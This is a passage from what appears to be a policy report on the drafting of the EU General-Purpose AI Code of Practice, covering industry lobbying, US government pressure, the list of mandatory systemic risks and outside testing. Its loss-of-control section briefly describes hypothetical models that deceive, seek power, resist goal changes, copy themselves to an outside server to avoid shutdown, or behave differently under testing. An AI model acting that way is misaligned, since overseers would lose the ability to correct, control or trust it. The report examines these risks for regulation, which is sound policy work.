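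The study also looked mainly at requests that succeeded. As a counterexample, Microsoft asked for the same kind of change on harmful manipulation and did not get it.

### What changed between the drafts

The third draft dropped all key performance indicators, the measures of whether a company is keeping a commitment. Article 56 of the Act mentioned them only "as appropriate", so the chairs were free to leave them out. Google had complained that the indicators in the second draft created "perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety work. But it apparently wanted to tie them more closely to the Code's aims and did not ask for their removal.

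In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They did not directly explain the choice, but in their drafting principles they warned against the "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", in a passage about making the rules hard to circumvent. A company can meet a numerical target without achieving its purpose, which is close to Google's point about incentives. The chairs may therefore have agreed with the criticism on its merits.

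An indicator would have let the AI Office compare companies on the same measure, whereas a report gives each company more freedom to choose what to emphasise. How much this loss matters depends on the quality of the indicators, since one that counted tests or documents would mostly have rewarded companies for paperwork.

Freshfields describes the cut from 16 safety commitments to ten as "consolidation rather than removal", with some technical material moved to annexes. The third draft, for example, had a separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life. The final text spreads this across other commitments, including the one on the Framework, which must set points at which the company will run further evaluations.

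Microsoft had asked for this kind of simplification and named four overlapping commitments to merge. Industry got a shorter chapter, but the chairs do not appear to have followed Microsoft's plan. Three of the four commitments, on risk analysis, safety mitigations and security mitigations, are still separate in the final Code. The chairs had also already said, when they published the third draft and before Microsoft filed its paper, that they were streamlining the text and that it was not yet as clear as they wanted.

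The significant losses are in the details of the commitments, so counting the commitments misses them. The third draft required security that met SL3, a level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. Under the final Code, a company sets and justifies its own security goal, and SL3 is only an optional reference point. Neither company paper had asked for this change, so if lobbying was the cause, it happened elsewhere. The final text also requires fewer companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports. That change matches a request from Google, which had called the public transparency requirements excessive.

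Other changes made the chapter stricter. Companies must now keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, instead of for twelve months after they retire it. They must also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, up from three.

Trade groups differed over how far the final Code met their requests. On the day of publication, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden". Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but wanted changes to its broad and vaguely worded duties to carry out checks. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), which represents Microsoft among others, was more positive, welcoming better protection of trade secrets, more flexibility and a closer fit with the scope of the Act. Microsoft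 had asked for all three in its paper on the third draft.

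## The US government's opposition

At the Brussels event where he rejected the second draft, Joel Kaplan also said that Meta would take its complaints to the new Trump administration. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli quote his promise to "make sure that they understand what we experience" in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Less than three months later, the US government was making many of the companies' complaints itself.

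### Two warnings in February 2025

A week after Kaplan spoke, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that some foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

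Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. But the EU laws Vance cited as examples were the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. Neither has much to do with how a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, so the drafters could take a general warning from his complaints but little guidance on their text.

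On 21 February, President Trump signed *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), a memorandum that promised tariffs and other responses when a foreign government imposes a "discriminatory" or "disproportionate" fine, tax or other burden on American companies. In deciding how to respond, the administration would consider regulations that could inhibit those companies' growth and any policy that could make them jeopardise their intellectual property. The memorandum also ordered the US Trade Representative to set up a process for businesses to report harmful foreign rules.

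The memorandum does not mention the AI Act or the Code, and its most specific orders concern taxes on digital services. But its criteria are broad enough to cover the Act and the Code. Developers had already complained that the drafts would expose trade secrets, which fits the memorandum's item on intellectual property. A fine under the Act, which can reach 3 per cent of these developers' annual sales, would have been a more obvious trigger than a voluntary code, but the Commission would not gain the power to impose one for more than a year.

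### The letter of April 2025

In April, the US Mission to the EU, the government's diplomatic office in Brussels, sent a letter about the Code. The letter is known only through press reports. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported on 25 April that the Mission had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue that the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter had arrived. The Mission had reason to write to national governments, because their representatives on the AI Board would help decide whether the finished Code was adequate.

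One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The source added that the US had offered to have its technology experts explain further to EU officials. A fuller version of the story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, reported the same person as saying that the US wanted the EU to halt the Act's entire phased implementation unless it addressed the American objections.

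A second outlet supported that account a few days later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, described a démarche, meaning a formal diplomatic request, with a detailed commentary that his news service, MLex, had seen. It asked the EU to pause the Act or at least to fix the Code by:

- giving companies more flexibility
- making the text less prescriptive
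- bringing it closer to the AI Act
- protecting trade secrets better
- clarifying how the Code relates to EU copyright law

Politico obtained the letter too. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, describes it as feedback on the third draft and quotes its complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". The letter also said the Code needed improvement "to better enable AI innovation", an aim the Commission had recently adopted.

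Some accounts made the demand sound more absolute than this. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported, citing Bloomberg, that the US insisted on the Code's withdrawal. Bloomberg's headline said "ditch", but its article says the letter opposed adoption of the Code "in its current form". It is more likely that the US wanted the Code changed, because a government that wanted it withdrawn outright would have had little reason to send a list of improvements.

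The letter's date is less certain. Bloomberg wrote on 26 April that the mission had contacted the Commission "in the last few weeks", while Politico put the letter in late April. The official comment period for the third draft had closed on 30 March, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). If Politico is right, the mission wrote almost a month after that deadline, though the drafters had not finished and could still consider its comments.

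The US government's complaints resembled those from industry. Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained of transparency rules that went beyond the Act, a risk to trade secrets, and too many obligations. Microsoft's paper on the third draft objected to provisions that were "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". The overlap is consistent with Kaplan's promise to brief the administration, but US officials could also have read the companies' public statements or reached the same view from their general dislike of EU technology rules.

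### How Brussels and the drafters responded

The Commission showed no public sign of retreat. In the same week as the first reports of the letter, it fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in competition cases. A spokesman for the US National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". The cases were unrelated to the Code, but the Commission was evidently willing to anger Washington then, which is some evidence against the idea that it would rewrite a technical document out of fear.

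In mid-May, Bengio said that the drafters should view the letter as helpful suggestions for improving the Code (Hersey, 2025, *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*). He may have been speaking diplomatically, since the Code needed American signatures. If he meant it literally, the chairs were ready to accept some of the US points on their merits, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a change made for that reason was a concession.

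In May, an AI Office official said American companies were still cooperating despite their government's opposition, Kroet reports in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. The official called the companies "very proactive" and had no sense that "they are pulling back because of a change in the administration". The official needed those companies to sign and so had good reason to sound confident, but most of the large American developers did sign that summer. The remarks don't cover what the companies were asking for, and companies can take part in the drafting while their government presses for a weaker text.

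### The complaint about forced signatures

After the Code came out, the US complaint shifted from the text to how the EU was getting companies to accept it. On 1 August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This probably referred to remarks two days earlier by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

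In the transcript of CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios said that the EU had American companies "over the barrel of a gun" because those that refused the Code would face the AI Act, which he described as more stringent and still poorly defined. He said that the companies wanted access to a big market and that it was "very unfortunate" to see the EU use such tactics.

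Kratsios was right that refusing to sign has drawbacks, and a company that finds the Act vague has good reason to take the route the regulator prefers. But the compulsion comes from the Act, not the Code. Meta did not lose access to the European market by refusing to sign.

His account of the Code's history was weaker. He said that it grew out of the EU's "inability to actually implement the act itself", but lawmakers had already provided for codes of practice in Article 56 of the Act in 2024. He also called the Act's risk categories antiquated because work on them began before today's language models existed. That is true of the original 2021 proposal, but the Code covers the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later in response to ChatGPT.

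In the same interview, Kratsios supported government work on some of the dangers in the safety chapter. He wanted federal experts to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a US standards agency to develop better ways to measure what models can do. But he didn't want such risks to be the "dominant driving force" of AI policy, and he preferred that existing regulators in fields such as medicine and transport write the rules for their own sectors. He and the nine experts therefore agreed on at least one danger worth testing for, but differed on whether a general regulator should be able to require the tests.

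### Did US pressure change the text?

The third draft appeared on 11 March, before the reports of the letter, and the final text on 10 July. The letter therefore cannot have caused any change made by March, including several of the concessions that critics disliked most. The third draft had already dropped the performance indicators and, as lawmakers complained in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), made the assessment of several risks to fundamental rights voluntary. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes how the drafters had softened the duty to use outside evaluators even earlier, in the second draft, which came out a month before Trump took office.

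The February warnings came before the third draft, so they could have influenced it. Nover suggested that month that criticism from Washington and Silicon Valley might be having an effect. By late March, when Fortune (2025) covered the lawmakers' protest, the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, had said that the EU would not trade away its values to placate the US. But the memorandum did not ask for any change to the Code, and Vance's warning was general, so neither made a specific request that could be compared with the March text.

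For the letter, a comparison is possible, at least in outline.

| What Washington asked for | What happened between March and July 2025 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in implementing the AI Act | No pause; the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August | None needed |
| More flexibility and less prescription | Companies could set their own security goal instead of meeting SL3, but had to keep some records for longer | Private company requests; the chairs' own judgement |
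| A closer fit with the AI Act | The Business Software Alliance welcomed a closer fit with the Act's scope | Developers' earlier complaints; the legal rule that a code cannot add duties |
| Better protection of trade secrets | Fewer companies had to publish summaries of their safety documents | Google's request for less publication |
| A clearer relationship with copyright law | Firmer wording overall, but no measure on checking outside datasets | Lobbying by developers and rights holders |

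The security change is the change most likely to reflect American influence. Its timing fits, it gives companies more flexibility, and neither of the two detailed company papers contains a request for it. But none of the press reports describes any reference to SL3 in the letter. The US government also had a reason to want the stricter rule, since most of the models it would have protected from theft were American, and the administration was very worried about rivals obtaining US technology. Other companies may have asked for the change privately, or the chairs may have decided that a fixed level would soon be out of date.

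The other matches are weaker because many people wanted the same changes. Slaughter and May noted when the third draft came out that the drafters had always planned to revise it, so some changes would have followed without any letter. Companies also had ways to influence the last stage directly. According to IAPP, the members of the European Parliament who protested about the late changes also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

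The Commission had itself promised to cut red tape in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, part of what EPRS calls a "challenging political situation" for the Code. In May, ten trade associations cited the plan in a statement published by EuroISPA (2025) and called the final Code the "perfect opportunity" to put it into practice. The US letter used the same argument, which may have helped it in Brussels but makes the letter's own effect, if any, harder to isolate.

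American pressure could also have affected the Code through companies' decisions about whether to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU judged the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, partly to calm relations with Washington, and that US companies threatened not to sign to show support for their government. If so, the administration made it easier for companies to refuse, and the drafters had to offer more to win them over. Such concessions would look just like the results of ordinary company lobbying. The theory is plausible, but Nemitz and Oueslati offer little evidence for it beyond Meta's refusal of the second draft.

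The case that US opposition affected the timetable is somewhat stronger. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the missed May deadline partly to criticism from US companies and the Trump administration. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet attributed it to "a number of requests" the Commission had received to keep the consultations open longer, but did not say who had made them, so the two explanations may overlap. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe blamed the drafters, telling Politico that they had lost months to proposals beyond the Act's scope. The letter probably added to the delay, but it became public close to the deadline, which the drafters would have struggled to meet anyway.

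The public evidence does not show that the US government caused any particular change to the safety chapter. Its opposition probably strengthened demands that companies were already making. Establishing more would require the detailed commentary that MLex saw and the unpublished drafts from between March and July.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

A pause soon had supporters inside the EU. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for one, and that a Czech deputy minister also wanted more time for companies. Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, said that the August 2025 deadline "will stand and be enforced".

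According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2026 delay to the high-risk rules came out of a simplification drive that followed complaints from businesses that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. Critics accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech. US pressure may have played some part, but the delay did not cover the rules that the April letter had singled out.

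The US government had not obtained the pause it asked for. Kratsios objected before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so his objections are weak evidence of what the administration wanted from the EU by late 2026. The February 2025 memorandum would matter most if the Commission fined an American developer, because the administration promised in it to respond to burdens such as fines with tariffs.

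## Which risks every signatory must assess

The argument over the list of risks divided people who mostly wanted a stricter Code. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, and organisations that defend fundamental rights, accused the drafters of making it optional to assess discrimination and risks to privacy and democracy. Assessment of the dangers that safety researchers study, such as loss of control, remained mandatory. The Act had left the drafters to choose which risks to list, and their choice mattered because a signatory runs evaluations, sets limits and adds safeguards only for the risks it has identified.

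### From six mandatory risks to four

The drafters changed the list in every version.

| Version | Every signatory must assess | Other risks | Discrimination, democracy and other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Optional | Discrimination mandatory; disinformation and election interference mandatory as forms of manipulation; privacy optional |
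| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a set of named risks | Discrimination mandatory; election interference still under manipulation; privacy among the risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A list that kept harmful manipulation but not discrimination | Signatories may add risks from an appendix | Discrimination, privacy and democratic processes all in the optional appendix |
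| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must search for others | Fundamental rights among the areas to search, with discrimination, privacy and democratic processes as examples |

Safety researchers also lost a separate entry for automated AI research. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, treated it as a risk of its own because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) made it part of "loss of human oversight". The final definition of loss of control still mentions models that create or improve other models. But a company whose models did most of its research under close supervision could argue that there was no loss of control, whereas the first draft would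 have covered that company regardless.

The definition of manipulation also became narrower. At first it included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The final version covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that mistakenly gave millions of voters the wrong polling date would probably fall outside it, because the error would not be strategic.

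The experts' first two drafts required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. One of the experts, Marta Ziosi, had done her doctoral work on algorithmic bias. In March 2025 the experts moved discrimination to the optional appendix. Fortune quotes the official summary of changes, which described the risks in that appendix as ones "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

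The drafters gave two reasons, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by a digital rights organisation. They thought other laws dealt with these risks better, including the Act's own rules for AI systems and EU law on data protection and online platforms. They also told companies to select such a risk for full assessment only if it was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models, a condition taken from Article 3(65).

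Discrimination already looked at risk of failing that condition in the second draft. The entry on manipulation used the Act's phrase about high-impact capabilities, but the entry on discrimination traced the risk to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Google and Microsoft also lobbied in that direction.

### How a signatory finds its risks

In the final version, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, combine a short fixed list with an open search. Appendix 1.4 contains the fixed list of four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory has to include:

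- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

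Measure 2.1 requires the company to look for other risks too. It starts by listing risks its model could pose in five areas, all from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that the company "will draw upon", including major accidents, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The company must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

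The company then analyses each candidate risk against three essential tests in Appendix 1.2.1, again taken from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The company also considers characteristics that aren't essential, such as how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could set it off. Appendix 1.3 lists many possible sources of risk, including long-horizon planning, discriminatory bias, and the number of people who use the model. If a candidate qualifies, the company writes scenarios for it and analyses it alongside the four specified risks.

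A signatory cannot use the three tests to drop any of those four risks, because the experts have already decided that those risks count. For any other risk, the signatory makes the first judgement itself. Where the appendix is unclear, the signatory must interpret it "in good faith", in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

### Why loss of control is on the list

The full definition starts with "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues list several ways this might happen, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. For example, a model working as an autonomous programmer might copy itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task.

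This entry mattered to safety researchers because a company writing its own list could easily have omitted it. In early 2025 there had been no major accident of this kind, much of the evidence came from experiments in artificial settings, and experts disagreed about how likely the danger was. A sceptical company could have argued that the danger was not yet "reasonably foreseeable", in the Act's words. Because it is a specified risk, sceptical companies must assess it too. The chapter also tells companies to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, which helps where there is little past data.

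Loss of control also requires different evidence from the other three risks. Those usually involve a person who misuses the model, so a company can reduce them considerably by refusing dangerous requests and closing accounts. Loss of control may involve no malicious user, so the company has to find out whether the model itself deceives people or evades oversight. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the chapter requires testing methods that reduce the risk of such deception.

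Rights advocates could reasonably ask why the Code required signatories to assess loss of control, which has so little history, but not discrimination, which people already experience. One answer is that loss of control fits the Act's wording better. A model that cannot plan or act on its own cannot escape supervision, so the risk arises mostly in the most advanced models. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions problems of control over models that do not follow human intent. This answers the legal question, but it doesn't show that loss of control is more urgent than discrimination.

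### Large-scale discrimination under the three tests

Suppose dozens of recruitment firms build their software on the same advanced model, and the model ranks applicants from an ethnic minority below equally qualified candidates. This risk easily meets the test of spreading along the value chain, because the flaw affects every product built on the model. The second draft gave nearly the same example, describing "illegal discriminatory patterns" that pass into many downstream systems.

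The impact on the EU market is also fairly clear, since the bias would keep people out of jobs across Europe. Such an impact might be harder to show for other rights violations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that an insult to someone's dignity may have little measurable effect on trade. They argue for a broader idea of the market that includes the rights protected within it, but concede that the Act's wording doesn't settle the matter.

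The difficult test is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider several readings. If "risk" means a whole category of harm, discrimination fails because much weaker models discriminate too. But most of the mandatory list would also fail on that reading, since older models can give some help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. On a much looser reading, the risk only has to come from something advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too. Discrimination then passes, because the ability to write text would count. The three scholars would prefer a more open rule but reject this reading as a matter of law, partly because the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

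They conclude that a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe. This fits the Code's descriptions of the specified risks. The entries on CBRN and cyber offence refer to "significantly lowering the barriers" for attackers, which only makes sense as a comparison with what those attackers could do before.

In the recruitment example, the company would have to compare its new model with weaker ones. It could give each model the same CVs under different names and measure the gap in the rankings. If the new model's gap was no larger, the company could conclude that the risk was not systemic, even if the model harmed many applicants.

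Some evidence suggests that the gap can grow. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against people who spoke it. That is a serious counterexample to the idea that bias is unrelated to capability, though one finding about one American dialect can't establish how a new model will treat job applicants in Europe. Employers might also leave more of the hiring decision to a more capable model, which could then pose a greater risk than its predecessor even if it were less biased.

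Discrimination can qualify as a systemic risk under the final Code, but a company has to show that it does, which isn't necessary for cyber offence.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during the final negotiations. Fortune published the letter in full.

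The lawmakers objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary". They wrote that they had never intended this, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret the law through a code. Their main legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover, a matter for Article 51, with which risks the provider of a covered model must assess. In the lawmakers' view, the provider had to assess every systemic risk the model posed, including risks to fundamental rights.

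The test for models and the test for risks are separate, but the Act links them. Its definition of the risks, in Article 3(65), includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The lawmakers quoted the harms listed in that definition but left out this opening condition. If the Act confuses the two tests, its negotiators are responsible, not the Code's drafters. Hacker and colleagues come close to saying so when they call the condition a "conceptual error" in the Act. They want the legislature to separate the two tests.

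The lawmakers had a better argument in Recital 110, which lists "harmful bias and discrimination" as an example of what general-purpose models can cause. An interpretation that always excluded discrimination would make that example pointless. The Commission can also designate a model partly because of its reach, so it would be odd to exclude harms that come from that reach. These are strong reasons not to treat rights risks as a lesser class, but they don't show that every company must assess discrimination for every model, because the risk must still satisfy Article 3(65) in each case.

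They also cited EU court rulings that reserve the essential rules of a law to the legislature. Those rulings prevent a code from widening the Act as well as from narrowing it. If the drafters had required signatories to assess a risk that Article 3(65) excludes, industry could have cited the same rulings against them.

The lawmakers somewhat overstated their case on democracy in the letter. They warned about election manipulation, but the third draft still required every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Their complaint about discrimination and restrictions on the freedom of information was stronger.

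Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, responded for the drafters, telling Fortune that they looked forward to further discussion. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, had met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent it and came away optimistic. He suspected that American pressure was behind the change, but said it would be "very naive" to think such concessions could satisfy the Trump administration.

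### The case for and against separate treatment

Civil society groups made broader objections. CAIDP, a research centre that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft had moved further from the "spirit" of the Act. The human rights organisation WITNESS recalls in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it asked the Commission to fix an "overly narrow and easily circumvented" definition of systemic risk.

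CDT gave the most detailed reply to the claim that other laws handle these risks better. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished AI systems, and many products built on a general-purpose model fall outside the high-risk categories. Even the provider of a high-risk system only has to manage risks it can reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information, and it can do little about a bias in someone else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out a developer that runs neither. The Digital Markets Act contains no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether it does.

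This answer is convincing because Article 3(65) contains no exception for risks that another law covers. The drafters also applied that reasoning inconsistently, keeping manipulation on the mandatory list even though Microsoft had made a similar argument about it. CDT was also right about who would bear the burden. Under the third draft, a small recruitment firm would have been responsible for finding bias in a model it couldn't retrain, with little information about the training data.

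CDT's legal arguments about the definition are weaker. It objected that the drafters had added a condition by asking whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, but that condition is in the Act. It also noted that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, includes privacy and environmental harm among systemic risks. Under Article 56, drafters are to take international approaches into account. But the report uses "systemic" more broadly than the Act does, so its list is weak evidence of what the Act covers.

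CDT's stronger argument rested on the Act's incident-reporting rules, which cover breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Lawmakers clearly expected general-purpose models to cause some harms of this kind. But these rules create a duty to report violations, not to test for them in advance.

The drafters' position also had practical merits. Europe already has data protection authorities and equality bodies, but no established regulator was responsible for checking whether an AI model could escape human control. A short mandatory list also lets a company study each risk in depth, and a proper test for biological weapons risk can take specialists weeks. A long list might have produced many superficial assessments. These are reasons to prioritize some risks, but they don't justify making the assessment of discrimination risks optional.

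### What the final text restored

In July, the experts reversed part of the change. They removed the optional appendix and made fundamental rights one of the five areas that every signatory must search for risks. The environment, which CDT said the third draft had left out altogether, became one of the examples.

The lawmakers probably deserve some of the credit for the change. They asked for it, and the Commission, which had to approve the Code, knew that they wanted it to reject any text that ignored their objections. But hundreds of participants could comment on the third draft in the same weeks, and the chairs held a workshop with civil society. The consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for the workshop and praised their openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The experts may also have decided on their own that they had read the Act too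 narrowly.

Critics disagree about how much the reversal achieved. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the safety chapter, welcomes a text that "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". WITNESS still thought private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests on rights. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, with a mandatory list "largely, though not exclusively" limited to traditional AI safety concerns. They find a "fundamental rights gap", because rights barely appear among the specified risks except in the entry on manipulation, and they doubt companies will give much attention to risks that are not specified.

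Hacker and colleagues' verdict is closer to the text than ALLAI's. The final Code no longer labels rights risks as optional, but it still gives the four specified risks a privileged position. They go slightly too far when they write that the Code "sidelines" rights, since a signatory must draw on non-discrimination and privacy when it compiles its list of candidate risks.

A conscientious company will therefore examine discrimination before each major release, but one in a hurry can assess the four specified risks and reject every other candidate by applying the specificity test strictly. The AI Office could object, but it might have to argue about how much more biased the new model is than a weaker one. It would have a much easier case against a company that had not assessed cyber offence.

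## Testing by outside evaluators

After a signatory identifies a risk, it has to find out how much of that risk its model poses, mostly by testing the model. Safety researchers and developers disagreed throughout the drafting about whether signatories could do all of that testing themselves.

### Why researchers wanted outsiders

A developer with a launch date has a reason to test its own model leniently, and it can also miss a dangerous ability by accident. For example, if a model refuses to answer half the questions in a test of whether it could help someone grow a pathogen, a hurried team might record a low score without investigating further. Testers with no stake in the launch have more reason to request a version that doesn't refuse and repeat the test.

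Some outsiders also know things that companies don't. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs gave the example of assessments that need sensitive national security information, which a government body is more likely to hold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

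Developers still have influence over the outside evaluators they hire, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. The rules on publication and retaliation therefore matter almost as much as the duty to bring in an outside evaluator.

### What companies objected to

Google and Microsoft complained about bottlenecks, exposed trade secrets and a shortage of qualified assessors. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objects to mandatory third-party assessments, but right afterwards says "Independent testing should be preferred". Google probably meant testing that a company arranges by choice.

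In the second draft, the chairs also recorded providers' fear of a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not sell a model until outside testers were satisfied. The chairs replied that the test results would be due only at release, in the Model Report, and that a company could disagree with them. Testers would therefore have no formal veto, but a company that released a model against their written advice would face hard questions if something went wrong.

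Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* focused on evaluators' access to models. The company sent it to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with enough time, computing power and help from engineers. It said the existing norm was to give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. For models already on sale, it wanted the Code to recognise alternatives such as bug bounties, which pay people who report faults.

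The security objection to outside testing is serious, because evaluators often learn most from the version with the fewest safeguards, which a criminal would also want. But a company can let evaluators work on its own premises or hardware, and the final Code allows both. Bug bounties are a poor substitute for this access, since they normally cover the public product with its safeguards switched on.

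The shortage of evaluators was a good reason to exempt companies that could not find a suitable one, but a weaker reason to make all outside testing voluntary, because evaluators have little incentive to hire staff and build secure facilities if developers can turn them away.

### How the duty changed

| Version | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "sufficient independent expert testing" | "meaningful independent testing", as appropriate |
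| Second draft, December 2024 | "qualified external assessors", if the company could not show that the model added no risk, or lacked the expertise to assess it | "secure and non-restrictive access" for outside assessors |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment, which Microsoft wanted the drafters to encourage and not require | A separate measure on outside assessment, which Microsoft also wanted to make optional |
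| Final Code, July 2025 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with two exceptions | "adequate free access" for an adequate number of evaluators |

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* highlighted external testing as a new feature of the first draft. The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. The chairs were unsure about the details and asked participants when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

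In the second draft, the chairs made the duty conditional. They wrote that some participants had asked for stricter rules and others for a fully voluntary commitment. They said their compromise followed their reading of Recital 114 of the Act, which mentions both internal and external testing. For new frontier models, the compromise conceded less than it seems to, because a company would have struggled to show that its model added no risk and would still have needed an outside assessor.

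After the third draft, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed making those conditions two of the three under which the Code would merely encourage outside testing, and joined them with "and" instead of "or". The final text is much closer to the second draft than to Microsoft's proposal.

Companies were still trying to remove the obligation in the spring of 2025. Microsoft sent its proposal to the German government on 8 April, and ten trade associations complained about external assessments in late May. The Future of Life Institute was still calling for compulsory testing in a version of its entry dated 30 June, ten days before publication. The obligation was therefore in dispute until late in the process, but this doesn't show that the chairs ever considered dropping it. Confirming that would require the unpublished drafts or accounts from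 the people involved.

### Before release: Appendix 3.5

Under Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk the company has identified. A new frontier model therefore needs outside tests for at least the four specified risks, unless an exception applies.

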